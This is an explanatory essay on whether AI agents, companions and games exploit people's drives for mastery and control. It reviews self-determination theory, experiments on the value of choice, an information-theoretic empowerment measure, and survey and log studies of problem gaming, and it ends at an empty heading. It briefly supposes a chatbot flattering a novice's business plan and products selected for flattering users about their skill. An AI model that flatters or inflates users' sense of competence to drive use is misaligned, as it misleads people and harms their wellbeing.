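# AI products that exploit human drives for mastery and control

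## What are the drives for mastery and control, and when is a product exploiting them?

People want to feel capable and to feel that what they do is their own choice. Psychologists have studied both desires since the middle of the twentieth century. Games have long appealed to them, and AI products now do too. An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks on a person's instructions, so someone who has never programmed can have a working program by the end of an evening. An AI companion is a chatbot built or used as a friend, partner or character, and its user steers the relationship by typing. Such products can satisfy these desires, but they can also exploit them so that people use the product more than they would endorse on reflection.

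Suppose a man sits down at eight in the evening to build a website for his running club by describing what he wants to a coding agent, which writes and runs the software. He means to stop at ten, but by then the calendar works and the sign-up form doesn't, so he types another request. Once the form works, he wants it to send reminders. At two in the morning he is still typing, though he has work at nine, and he feels more capable at this than at anything else he has done all month. Nobody made him stay, and he may simply have had a very good evening. We can't tell from the number of hours. It depends on what he can now do, what he will think of the night a week later, and how the agent came to behave as it does.

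### Three needs

Much of the research on why people enjoy games and software draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation founded by Deci and Ryan. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) names three psychological needs. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are willing and one's own. Competence is the sense of acting effectively and improving, and relatedness is the sense of being connected to others and mattering to them. Deci and Ryan compare these to a plant's need for water, because people do well when all three are met and badly when any one is not, whether or not they say they care about it. A desire for power is not a need in this sense, because many people live well without it.

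Need satisfaction is an experience that meets a psychological need. Need frustration is worse than a lack of satisfaction, because the situation actively thwarts the need, as a bullying manager thwarts autonomy. People whose psychological needs go unmet often settle for a substitute, whereas hungry people look harder for food. Deci and Ryan consider an unusually strong desire for control to be one of these substitutes, a way of compensating for earlier thwarting rather than a sign of a strong inborn need. If they are right, a product that caters to someone's desire for control may be serving the substitute rather than the underlying need.

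The theory grew out of experiments on what makes people lose or keep interest in a task they already like. Rewards for doing the task, deadlines and surveillance tend to reduce interest, while a choice about how to do it tends to raise interest. Praise also raises interest, but only when people feel responsible for their performance. So the agent's cheerful reports of success should do little to raise the interest of the man with the website unless he feels that the site is his own work, regardless of how much of it he did.

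Autonomy is easy to confuse with control. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) warns designers against this mistake and points out that a person can give up control willingly. A passenger who is glad to let a friend drive has autonomy but no control over the car, while a pilot whose airline has bullied him into an extra shift has a great deal of control and little autonomy. Perceived control is how much a person believes their actions change the outcome, and actual control is how much they do.

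Peters and colleagues also call the three needs safe targets for design because, they argue, nobody can feel too competent or too willing. But they describe addictive technology as satisfying needs at one level while frustrating them at another. *Technology*, a page on the theory's website, gives the standard example. A game or social media app repeatedly satisfies autonomy and competence in the moment, while compulsive use damages the user's work and relationships and weakens their sense of control. The two claims are compatible only if we judge need satisfaction across a person's whole life. A designer who checks it only during use would count compulsive late-night use as a success.

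### Choosing for its own sake

The idea that people have a drive to affect the world predates self-determination theory. Deci and Ryan trace their approach most directly to the Harvard psychologist Robert White, who wrote *Motivation reconsidered* (1959). Experimental psychologists of the time, following Clark Hull, explained behaviour by bodily deficits such as hunger and thirst. Psychoanalysts stressed sex and aggression, as the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White* recounts. Neither school had a good explanation for why a well-fed child stacks blocks in order to knock them down. White proposed a motive to affect one's surroundings, which operates between bouts of bodily need, and he named it effectance.

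If people have a drive for control, they should value choosing even when it gains them nothing. Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, tested this while scanning participants' brains. Participants saw a cue showing whether they would pick between two options or have to accept the computer's pick. Both options had the same chance of a reward, so choosing gave no advantage. Participants still liked the cues that signaled a choice more, and those cues increased activity in the ventral striatum, a region that also responds to rewards. The liking is stronger evidence than the brain activity that participants valued choosing, because the striatum also responds to things other than pleasure.

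Romaniuk, Sandu and colleagues (2019), in *The Neurobiology of Personal Control During Reward Learning*, ran an adapted version with 122 people, and 93% preferred the trials on which they chose for themselves. Some of them may have preferred those trials only because they won more. In this version, one card paid out far more often than the other. The computer copied each participant's earlier choices to keep winnings level, but the median participant still earned only about 62% as many points on the computer's trials as on their own.

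Measuring the drive for control in money is more persuasive. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) analysed data from 50 people who picked between pairs of shapes. In one block the right shape won £10 and the wrong one nothing; in the other the right shape avoided a £10 loss. The experimenters told participants to look for the rules, if any, that made some shapes better. There were none, so each pick had a 50% chance of being right. Participants could then hand each pick to an algorithm with a stated success rate and fee. Some algorithms were worse value than guessing. One that was right 90% of the time and charged £5 would return £4 on average, by the paper's calculation, against £5 for guessing. On half the trials, though, using the algorithm had the higher expected return.

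Participants delegated only about 29% of their picks. They kept the choice almost half the time when delegating would have earned them more, and delegated about 5% of the time when it would not have. On average, the algorithm had to be worth £3.15 more than their own guess before they were as likely to delegate as not, and £4.18 more when losses were at stake. Part of this was overconfidence, since they put their own accuracy at 57%. Allowing for each person's estimate of their own accuracy reduced the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. These premiums are measured at the point of indifference; participants' actual choices lost them less, around 70p a trial. Participants also judged fairly accurately how well they were delegating, and the paper concludes that they knowingly gave up money to keep control.

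Every advisor in that experiment was an algorithm, so distrust of algorithms could explain some of the premium, but probably not all of it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, who let people bet on either themselves or a human partner to answer a quiz question. They gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to bet on themselves. The result for losses is less certain. *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses* (Leotti and Delgado, 2014) found that people preferred choice cues only when they stood to gain. The desire to choose also varies from person to person. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera and colleagues, 2023) found that it persisted when choosing brought no extra reward, and that it shifted with people's attitude to risk and with how controllable the situation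 was.

People will pay for a choice, at least when there is something to win, and in the shapes experiment they paid for one that had no effect on the result.

### Measuring actual control

To say that someone feels more in control than they are, one needs some account of how much control they have. Researchers in artificial life and robotics have a measure for this, called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as how much an agent, whether a person, an animal or a robot, can reliably and perceptibly influence the world. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) gives the version for a single step:

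$$\text{empowerment}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *s* is the present situation, *A* the action, *S′* the state that follows, as far as the agent can observe it, and *p(a)* the probability that the agent picks each action. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the result. It equals *H(S′)* − *H(S′|A)*, the uncertainty about the result before learning the action minus the uncertainty left afterwards. The maximum is the value of *I* for the most informative mix of actions available. Empowerment therefore measures what someone could do from their present situation, even if they do nothing.

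A screen has four buttons, each of which leads to a different result. If a user presses them equally often, an onlooker faces four equally likely results, which is log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning which button she pressed removes all of it, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If all four buttons led to the same result, the onlooker would have no uncertainty to remove, and the user's empowerment would be 0 bits. The buttons could still have different colours and a satisfying click, and she might feel exactly as free as before.

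We also get zero if every button produces one of the four results at random. The onlooker starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and still has 2 bits after he learns which button she pressed, so the difference is 0. A lot happens on the screen, but her choice of button doesn't affect any of it. Likewise, which shape a participant picked carried no information about the payoff.

Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from the agent's own estimate of it, which depends on how good a picture of the world the agent has. That is the gap between actual and perceived control, in bits. (How a machine can widen the gap is a later subject.)

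Empowerment has a serious flaw as a measure for judging products, because it counts every kind of influence alike. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can choose an interface that gives broad influence over things irrelevant to the person's goals, instead of one through which the person could attain every goal they might have. When nothing is random, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Ten on-off settings for a companion character's appearance, for example, allow 1,024 different looks, or 10 bits, while a button that really deletes the stored conversations adds only one bit. A user who cares about her privacy would gladly give up all ten settings for that button, so judging a product requires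 asking whether people can get what they came for, as well as counting their options.

### Four conditions

Neither self-determination theory nor empowerment says when a product exploits anyone. The test below is a working one, assembled from the ideas above, and it has no standing in law or in psychology. A product exploits the drives for mastery and control when all four of these hold:

1. It raises the user's felt competence or felt autonomy.
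2. The feeling outruns what the user can actually do or decide.
3. The person uses it more than they would endorse on reflection, meaning when rested, informed about how the product works, and not in the middle of using it.
4. The maker gains from that excess, and the design was selected for the gain, knowingly or not.

"Knowingly or not" is there because companies choose designs by experiment. A company can show two versions of an app to different users and keep the one that brings more of them back. If that version works by flattering people about their skill, the company has selected for flattery, even if no employee intended or noticed it.

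A good tool raises felt competence and stops there. An accountant who has learned to use a spreadsheet feels capable because she is: she can find an error in the books that she couldn't have found before. She closes the program when the accounts are done. Its maker earns money from her, but from hours she is glad to have spent, so there is no excess for the maker to gain from. A good game does the same. Clearing a hard level is of no use outside the game, but the skill is real inside it, and a player who has cleared the level honestly can usually do it again. (How games produce these feelings comes next.)

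A product can also meet only part of the test. Someone who plays a fair game until dawn and regrets it every time has a problem with overuse, but the game hasn't given them a false idea of their abilities. A chatbot that calls a novice's business plan brilliant has misled her, but she isn't overusing it if she consults it for ten minutes a month. Both cases may deserve attention, but they are different wrongs with different remedies.

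The agent has clearly made the man with the running club feel more competent. Whether he is as competent as he feels depends on whether he could repair the sign-up form, or at least tell that it had broken. Whether he overused the agent depends on his own judgment, preferably not made on a groggy morning. Only the maker's records could show how it arrived at the agent's habits, such as offering a next step at the end of each reply.

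### Enjoying a thing and wishing to stop

People can enjoy using a technology even when they think they use it too much. Bennett and Mekler (2024), in *Beyond Intrinsic Motivation*, found people who did. They asked 497 adults to describe a technology they used often. Half, chosen at random, described one they felt good about, and the other half described one they didn't. Each participant then rated six kinds of motivation for using it. One was amotivation, or acting without any real intention. The other five ranged from outside pressure, through guilt and personal values, to intrinsic motivation, or doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. A statistical procedure then sorted the answers into five profiles.

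One group of users combined high amotivation with intrinsic motivation of about 5 on a 7-point scale. In their written accounts, 63% of them described compulsion or empty habit, and 61% said the technology was bad for people. One called Instagram "a weird hate/love relationship". They still felt about as responsible for the outcomes of their use as the most contented users in the sample.

These percentages describe one profile and shouldn't be read as rates among users in general. Only about a tenth of its members were describing a technology they felt good about, so their complaints are no surprise. What is surprising is how much they enjoyed the thing they were complaining about. Nearly three-quarters of them had written about social media, and AI chatbots made up only 3% of the technologies in the whole sample, so the study shows that the combination exists and says little about how often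 AI produces it. (Measuring compulsive use of AI is a harder job, and a later one.)

However, these users reported very low satisfaction of all three needs, when they should have reported high satisfaction if they had stayed because the technology met their needs for competence and autonomy. Bennett and Mekler offer two explanations, both of which they find plausible, but their data can't separate them. The technology may meet the needs moment to moment, inside a "bubble", with no effect on the rest of life. In that case people should give high ratings when asked about the minutes of use and low ones when asked about their lives. Or people may enjoy the technology for other reasons, such as novelty and stimulation, that have nothing to do with the three needs. The difference matters for the test above because a feed that holds people by novelty alone may leave them just as sorry about the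 lost hours, even if it never made them feel capable or free and so didn't exploit a drive for mastery or control.

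## How do games make players feel capable and free?

A woman who plays Super Mario after work isn't paid for it or tested on it, so she probably keeps playing because the play itself is rewarding. Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski (2006), in *The motivational pull of video games*, proposed that games motivate people largely by satisfying psychological needs. They wrote a questionnaire to measure this satisfaction and used it in four studies. Other researchers have since cited the paper more than 2,600 times.

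### The 2006 studies

In the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction questionnaire, players rate statements from 1 to 7. One competence item is "I felt very capable and effective", and one autonomy item is "I did things in the game because they interested me". Other items cover relatedness to other players, how intuitive the controls were, and presence (the sense of being inside the game's world).

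In the first study, 89 undergraduates played Super Mario 64, a game of jumping between suspended platforms, for 20 minutes. Students who felt more autonomous or more competent enjoyed the game more. With competence held constant, students one standard deviation higher on autonomy were 0.49 of a standard deviation higher on enjoyment. The corresponding figure for competence was 0.34. For the wish to play again, the figures were 0.38 for autonomy and 0.39 for competence. The students could then keep playing or switch to another popular game, which they knew only from its Amazon description. Fifty-four switched and 31 stayed. Felt competence predicted who stayed, but felt autonomy did not. This was the only choice the researchers observed directly in the four studies.

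In the second study, 50 students played Zelda: Ocarina of Time, which had an average review score of 97.8%, and A Bug's Life, which had 56.6%, for 40 minutes each on separate days. They enjoyed Zelda more, rating it 4.56 against 3.60 on the seven-point scale, and felt more competent and autonomous while playing it. The more a student's ratings of competence and autonomy favoured Zelda, the more that student preferred to play it again. But the games also differ in story, music and much else, any of which could have raised all of Zelda's ratings together.

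For the third study, 58 students tried up to four well-reviewed games: Super Mario 64 again, a fighting game, a space shooter and a racing game. The researchers could then compare each student's ratings across games, which removes the effect of people who rate everything highly. Based on the variances in the paper, feelings of competence and autonomy accounted for about 70% of the variation in a student's enjoyment from game to game and about two-thirds of the variation in the wish to play again.

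The fourth study surveyed 730 members of an online forum, nearly all of them men, who had played massively multiplayer games, in which large numbers of people share one virtual world. They reported playing 19 hours a week on average. Autonomy again had the strongest link with enjoyment, at 0.49, followed by competence at 0.24 and relatedness at 0.12. These three needs, together with three other motives and gender, explained 45% of the variation in enjoyment but only 11% of the variation in weekly hours. One of the other motives was achievement, a desire for power, competition and command of the game's mechanics. Players who scored high on it played more and reported a worse mood afterwards. That fits Deci and Ryan's decision to leave the desire for power off their list of needs, and it suggests that a motive can keep people playing without doing them much good.

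Nearly all these results come from ratings that each player gave in one sitting, so we can't tell which feeling came first. Players who enjoyed a game are likely to remember it as interesting and themselves as good at it. The wording of the scales also overlaps, since the autonomy scale covers whether players did things because they were interested and the enjoyment scale covers whether they found the game boring. One competence item, about whether the game kept players on their toes without overwhelming them, describes a well-balanced game as much as a feeling.

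A high competence score also does not show that a player is good at the game. *The pleasures of success* used software to record how well 213 people did in a game of running and jumping. Those who did better enjoyed it more, and their greater feeling of efficacy helped to explain why. In an ordinary game, then, felt competence has at least some connection with real performance.

### Controls, feedback and choice

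Experiments that change a single feature are better evidence of cause. *Time Well-Spent?* (Rigby and Ryan, 2016) describes one by Peng, Lin, Pfeiffer and Winn, who built an exercise game with features they could switch on and off. One feature let players customise their character, and another adjusted the difficulty to suit them. Both affected how much players enjoyed the game and wanted to play again, and did so by changing how autonomous and competent players felt, as the theory predicts.

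Intuitive controls work less directly. A player has to find the jump button before getting good at jumping. In the Mario study, students who found the controls easy also tended to want to play again, but the coefficient for controls fell from 0.57 to 0.13 once the analysis accounted for competence and autonomy. In the second study, easy controls were associated with motivation in Zelda but not in A Bug's Life. Rigby calls learning the controls a game's "price of admission", and making them easy does little for a game with little else to offer.

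Feedback tells players whether they are succeeding. Many designers believe it should be lavish, with a burst of light and sound for every touch. *How does Juicy Game Feedback Motivate?* (Kao, Ballou and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,699 people who played a knight fighting monsters. In some versions the sword flashed spectacularly at every swing, whether or not it hit anything, and in others it did so only on a hit. Players who saw the effects only on a hit felt more competent, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale. In a separate comparison, players who saw spectacular effects at every swing felt less competent than those who got plain feedback, by 0.43 points. The researchers suspect that the constant effects made hits hard to see, so players couldn't tell what they had achieved. Lavish effects for pressing a button may also make the same effects less rewarding when players do something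 hard.

One result of the same experiment fits poorly with self-determination theory. After ten minutes the players rated their experience, and then they could leave at any time. Players who were more curious stayed longer, by roughly a minute for each point of curiosity, but those who had enjoyed themselves more did not. Success-dependent feedback raised curiosity as well as competence, perhaps because players wanted to find out whether the next blow would land. Random variety in the effects did not raise curiosity.

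Points, ranks and levels make progress visible over longer periods. A player who goes from level four on Monday to level nine on Friday can see that she is getting somewhere. In a role-playing game, though, a higher level usually makes the character stronger, so the player may easily beat monsters that once killed her character even if her own skill hasn't improved.

Designers support autonomy by letting players create a character, choose among missions or find their own way to a goal. Players can also feel autonomous without many routes, because they can willingly follow the only one available. Ryan and colleagues chose Super Mario 64 partly because it moves players through its challenges in a fairly fixed order, and they expected competence to matter more than autonomy there. However, autonomy was more strongly linked to enjoyment.

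A game's theme may matter less than the challenges and choices it offers. Rigby and Ryan report studies in which they and Przybylski toned down the violence in violent games without changing the challenges or choices. Players were just as motivated as before.

### Flow

Sometimes a player becomes so absorbed that she stops noticing the time or thinking about herself, and one action leads to the next without deliberation. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called this state flow. Its main conditions are a challenge that matches the player's skill and clear feedback on how she is doing. Her attention wanders if the game is too easy, and if it is too hard, she fails without learning what would have worked. Clear feedback lets her correct her next attempt without stopping to think. Flow is a way of attending, while felt competence is a player's judgment of how well she is doing, which she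 may make only afterwards.

Designers widely accept that challenge should match skill, but experiments have produced conflicting results about how much this matters. Klarkowski, Johnson and colleagues had 45 people play versions of a game designed to be too easy, balanced or too hard, and players generally rated the balanced version well. Two later experiments used an AI opponent to control the difficulty. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Cutting, Deterding and colleagues found that matching difficulty to skill did not affect engagement or enjoyment (*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*). Deterding and Cutting (2023) had 309 people play a board game resembling Go, and found that its real difficulty affected how balanced players thought it was but not how they behaved (*Objective difficulty-skill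 balance impacts perceived balance but not behaviour*). I would give these two experiments more weight than the one with 45 people, because the researchers fixed their predictions beforehand and at least one of the experiments was several times larger.

In three games where players build levels for one another, levels of medium difficulty were the most popular. *Leveling up fun*, by Brändle, Wu and Schulz, analysed ratings of 7,994 levels in Robozzle, a puzzle game; 138,662 in Trackmania, a racing game; and 115,032 in Super Mario Maker. The Robozzle result is weak evidence, because its difficulty scores came from the players, who may call a level "medium" because they liked it. The Super Mario Maker result is stronger, because the researchers could calculate difficulty from the share of players who failed to finish. But players of that game also liked very easy levels, and they preferred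 levels about as hard as the label had led them to expect.

Brändle and colleagues think people enjoy such levels largely because they learn from them, and that a task is fun while the player's predictions about it are improving. Predictions usually stop improving early in a trivial task and hardly improve at all in an impossible one. This view might also explain why balancing difficulty sometimes does nothing on its own, because an opponent that keeps adjusting to the player can suppress her sense of progress.

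The researchers tested the idea with two games that paid nothing for doing well. In the first, 98 people guessed which number a machine would produce next. Some machines were nearly constant and others almost random, and after three guesses people could switch to a new one. They stayed longest with machines that varied a little. In the second, 44 people uncovered numbers hidden under the tiles of a grid. They stayed longest with grids where neighbouring tiles were similar enough to make good guesses possible, but not with the most predictable grids. They also opened more tiles when the numbers were high, even though high numbers earned them nothing.

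The learning theory fits these results only loosely. In both experiments, people's favourite material was somewhat easier than the material that kept the simulated learner, at its main settings, learning longest. So the fun probably comes partly from learning and partly from simply succeeding.

### Moves that open up more moves

If players want control as well as success, they should value a discovery for what it lets them do next. Brändle, Stocks and colleagues looked for this in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), using the records of 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2, an online game that offers no outside reward. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth, or a human from clay and life. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560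 possible combinations produce anything. The average player tried 158 combinations. Sixteen people tried more than 10,000, and nine found every element.

Empowerment here is simpler than the measure in bits. It is the number of new elements that an element can lead to. A human leads to 83, while an alien leads only to a UFO. The game doesn't display these counts, so players have to guess them from what they know of the world. They seem to have guessed well, because they were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was empowering. They were also more likely to keep playing after finding empowering elements. Success by itself made them less likely to continue, and the researchers suggest this may be because players like to finish with a success.

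In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a smaller game with ordinary pictures and names. Another 98 played a game with the same underlying combinations, but with scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Flut", which took away their ability to guess. The first group tried 466 combinations on average and favoured empowering elements, as the online players had. The second group tried 159 and showed no such preference. Unlike the online players, both groups received money for finding new elements.

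Players may instead have found a human more interesting to make than an alien, whatever it led to. Scrambling the pictures would then have removed that interest as well as the ability to plan ahead. Still, control seems to matter outside this game. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that both children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are when they experiment to learn about cause and effect.

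### Immediacy, consistency and density

People also get these satisfactions outside games. They feel competent when they mend a bicycle and autonomous when they choose to take a walk. Rigby and Ryan (2011), in *Video Game Addiction*, an article based on their book *Glued to Games*, argue that games differ in how they provide these satisfactions, and name three properties. Immediacy means the satisfaction is available at once. Someone with a phone can be playing within ten seconds, while a football match may begin with an hour in the car. Consistency means effort reliably brings the promised reward, whereas at work, office politics can deny someone a promotion. Density means opportunities and feedback come in rapid succession.

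Work and school could hardly match this, even if everyone running them wanted to. A designer can arrange every task in a game around the player's experience, because the tasks serve no other purpose. A nurse's tasks depend on who falls ill, and she may never learn whether a patient she sent home took her advice. A pupil may get an essay back two weeks after handing it in, when the class has moved on. One teacher also can't set a different pace for each of thirty children. Everyone who plays a single-player game can succeed, but promotions and places in the school team are scarce, so one person's success often means another's disappointment.

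Rigby and Ryan believe that these properties make games especially attractive to people whose daily lives leave their needs unmet, and that these people run the greatest risk of playing too much. Testing this requires surveys and play logs. The argument does not imply that the satisfaction itself is harmful. An employee who gets no recognition at work may be responding sensibly by playing for an hour in the evening.

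### Mood after play

The 2006 studies also measured how students felt before and after a session, and found little benefit on average. Students usually had less energy afterward, and their mood did not change on average. Their self-esteem rose after Zelda but fell after all four games in the third study. The students played in a laboratory for course credit, and someone else had chosen the games.

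Players differed in ways the averages don't show. Those who felt more competent during play generally had more positive changes in mood, energy or self-esteem, though the pattern varied from game to game. In the first study, mood and self-esteem rose among the students who chose to keep playing Mario and fell among those who switched. The forum members, who chose their own games, reported better moods after play when they felt autonomous and competent in the game. *All bang, little buck* (Ballou and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research since then, reports that people whose games satisfy their needs tend to have better mental health both during play and afterwards.

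Players who feel competent and free in games tend to be happier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if satisfying these needs were itself harmful. Games may not be the whole cause, since happier people may also find it easier to feel competent and free. But a woman who returns to Zelda because she is getting better at it, and feels cheerful afterwards, has no reason to resist being drawn to the game.

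## Do people play more when a game meets these needs?

Players who feel capable and free in a game usually say they want to play it again, but they may not play more. In the 2006 studies, need satisfaction was associated far more closely with enjoyment than with weekly hours of play. If a feeling of mastery doesn't affect how much people play, it is unlikely to cause overuse.

### The need density hypothesis

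Rigby and Ryan's need density hypothesis holds that problem gaming is most likely when a game satisfies needs that the rest of a person's life frustrates. Suppose two boys love the same online football game. One gets on well at school, while the other is failing most of his subjects and eats lunch alone. For the second boy, the game may be his only source of success and company, so he has more reason to keep playing past midnight. He then does worse at school and drops the few other things he enjoyed, which leaves him more dependent on the game.

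To test this, researchers ask people about their needs and about symptoms of problem gaming, such as trying to cut down and failing, or losing a friend over a game. (The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder as a diagnosis, while the American Psychiatric Association lists it as a condition for further study.) A simple version of the statistical model is

$$P = b_0 + b_1F + b_2S + b_3(F \times S)$$

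Here *P* is a person's symptom score, *F* is how frustrated their needs are outside games, and *S* is how well games satisfy them. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are positive and *b*₃ is zero, a frustrated boy with a satisfying game will still have the highest score, but only because the two amounts add up. If games compensate for a bad life, a satisfying game should also be riskier for a frustrated person than for a contented one. That requires a positive *b*₃, which statisticians call an interaction.

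### Surveys of problem gaming

Mills, Milyavskaya and colleagues found a small interaction of this kind in *Exploring the pull and push underlying problem video game use* (2018). They surveyed 922 adults, recruited mostly through social media, email and word of mouth. Problem gaming scores were 0.33 of a standard deviation higher for each standard deviation of frustration in daily life, and 0.26 higher for each standard deviation of need satisfaction in a person's favourite game. The interaction was 0.075 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.136). People who felt little frustration also had more symptoms if their favourite game satisfied their needs more, but the link was weaker.

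Other researchers disagree about whether satisfying these needs in games is more strongly linked to gaming disorder when people's lives don't satisfy them. Allen and Anderson (2018), in *Satisfaction and frustration of basic psychological needs in the real world*, reported strong support for this hypothesis, because disorder scores were highest among people with low satisfaction in life and high satisfaction in games. Bender and Gentile (2020), in *Internet Gaming Disorder*, surveyed two samples of 720 and 808 adult players. Players who satisfied their needs in games reported more symptoms, but satisfaction in the rest of life didn't change the strength of that link.

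The most careful of these surveys also found no interaction. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Investigating the Motivational and Psychosocial Dynamics of Dysregulated Gaming*, preregistered their predictions and used a nationally representative sample of 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds, of whom 525 played online games. Frustration in daily life accounted for 13% of the variation in symptoms. A lack of satisfaction accounted for 2.4%, below the 4% that the researchers had chosen as the smallest effect worth pursuing. A sample of 525 could easily miss an interaction as small as the one Mills and colleagues found, so the two results are compatible. If the interaction exists, it is probably small. The survey is also better evidence about mild trouble than about disorder, since 44% of the online players reported no symptoms and fewer than 1% reported seven or more of the nine.

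*Are Video Games and School Conflictual or Complementary Contexts* (Bradt, Vermote and colleagues, 2024) compared how well games and school satisfied the needs of 309 Belgian adolescents, all of whom played daily and 95% of whom were boys. Problem gaming was higher among those whose needs games satisfied better than school did, which the researchers count as support for the hypothesis. But this comparison sets adolescents who are happy in games and unhappy at school against adolescents in the opposite position, so school alone could produce the whole difference. Satisfaction at school was associated with fewer gaming problems, while satisfaction in games had no significant correlation with them. The adolescents also rated their satisfaction about equally in games (3.95 out of 5) and at school (3.85), and those satisfied in one tended to be satisfied in the other, which doesn't fit well with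 the idea that games supply what school lacks.

Frustration in life is more consistently linked to problem gaming than the interaction is, and it is also linked to problem gambling. Vuorinen, Savolainen and colleagues (2022), in *Basic psychological needs in gambling and gaming problems*, surveyed 1,530 Finnish adults. Among people prone to such problems, each extra point of frustration on a seven-point scale was associated with a 34% higher gaming-problem score and a 22% higher gambling-problem score, after adjusting for age, gender and mental health. High need satisfaction was not associated with an absence of problems. The researchers didn't ask what people got out of the games, so they couldn't test whether a satisfying game makes frustration more dangerous.

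Games can also frustrate needs, leaving players feeling pressured, excluded or like failures. Luján-Barrera, Cervera-Ortiz and Chóliz (2025), in *In-Game Need Satisfaction, Frustration, and Gaming Addiction Patterns Across Subgroups of Adolescents*, surveyed 1,174 players aged 10 to 15 at schools in Valencia. Gaming disorder scores correlated 0.49 with frustration during play and 0.34 with satisfaction. Weekend playing time correlated 0.36 with satisfaction and only 0.08 with frustration. So the children who played longest tended to find games satisfying, while those with the most symptoms of disorder were more likely to feel frustrated.

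Luján-Barrera and colleagues believe that this pattern calls the need density hypothesis into question. Their case is incomplete, because they didn't measure the children's needs outside games, but it counts against the simple idea that problem gamers leave a frustrating life for a satisfying game. Allen and Anderson likewise found that frustration in games and frustration in life were both associated with higher disorder scores, so some problem gamers may be unhappy in both.

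All of these surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the need frustration or the gaming came first. A teenager who plays until three in the morning and argues with his parents about it will probably feel pressured and incompetent the next day. Someone in a low mood may also choose the gloomier answer to every question. In the Finnish survey, need frustration and poor mental health had a correlation of 0.74, which makes them hard to separate. People may also misremember how long they play. Ballou and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between reported and logged playing time, though some of that mismatch may come from play on devices that their logs didn't cover.

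### A month of play logs

Ballou and Deterding's Basic Needs in Games (BANG) model describes how needs should affect both play and mental health. Satisfaction comes only after a session starts, so the model includes expectations to explain why someone starts playing. A player who felt capable last night expects to feel capable tonight, so she switches the game on. Frustration in the rest of her life should make that prospect more attractive. According to the model, long hours of play do harm only when they displace sleep, friends or other things the player's needs depend on.

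*All bang, little buck* tested these predictions against digital trace data, the automatic logs of what people did. The first of its two studies was preregistered and followed 555 American adults aged 18 to 40 for 30 days. Participants had linked their Xbox, Steam or Nintendo Switch accounts, so the researchers could see when they played and for how long. Each day they filled in a short survey about their latest gaming session and the past 24 hours. They played almost 18 hours a week on average.

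The main analysis compared each person's days with that person's average. Some people rate everything highly, and some have more free time than others. Either difference could make satisfaction and play appear related across people, even if a good session never led anyone to play again.

People were not reliably more likely to play in the next 24 hours after a game had satisfied their needs more than usual. The log-odds of playing rose by an estimated 0.04 for each point on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.12. Someone with an even chance of playing would therefore have a 51% chance after a session one point more satisfying than usual, or 53% at the top of the interval. Frustration in daily life wasn't followed by more play either. Its coefficient was −0.08, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.00, which suggests slightly less play after a frustrating day, or no difference.

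The researchers also tested the combination central to the need density hypothesis, a satisfying game and a frustrating day. People who had both were not reliably more likely to play afterwards. The result was the same when the researchers looked only 6 or 12 hours ahead, or counted minutes of play. Competence in the game, analysed separately from the other needs, had a coefficient of 0.05, which was still compatible with zero. People did report more satisfaction in games when they had played during the 24 hours before the survey, but this may simply be because they remember recent sessions more fondly.

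The ratings did carry some information. When a person's satisfaction in games was a point above their average, their satisfaction in life that day was 0.24 points above its average, as the model predicts. But there was little support for the model's prediction that satisfaction in life falls when play displaces something important. Participants said what they would probably have done if they hadn't played, and about 40% of the time it was something important, such as sleep or work. In those cases, their satisfaction in life was only 0.06 points lower on the seven-point scale. This is weak evidence, since people may not know what they would otherwise have done.

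The second study was exploratory and used PowerWash Simulator, a game in which players clean dirty objects with a pressure washer. It covered 101,602 sessions by 8,969 players, although only about 22,700 of those sessions were usable in the model of session length. About every ten minutes, the game asked players how they felt, including how competent they felt and whether they were doing what they really wanted to do. Because players answered during play, their ratings relied much less on memory than answers to a survey the next afternoon would.

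Satisfaction was again only weakly related to how long people played. The model predicts that a player whose rating rose from the bottom to the top of a ten-point scale would play 5.9 minutes longer (interval from 1.4 minutes shorter to 14.2 minutes longer) and start the next session 3.7 hours sooner (interval from 0.9 to 5.6 hours). Only the second interval excludes zero. But players' ratings rarely changed that much. A typical change between sessions was about 0.7 points, and a rise of that size predicts roughly half a minute of extra play and a return about 20 minutes sooner.

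Ballou and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, which used logs of play in Animal Crossing and Plants vs. Zombies. Need satisfaction correlated only 0.07 with playing time over two weeks, accounting for about half of one per cent of the variation. Mills and colleagues instead asked people to estimate their own hours, and found a coefficient of 0.35 for satisfaction. The studies differ in other ways too, but the contrast is a good reason to distrust self-reported hours as evidence that satisfying games make people play more.

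### Reward, habit and satiation

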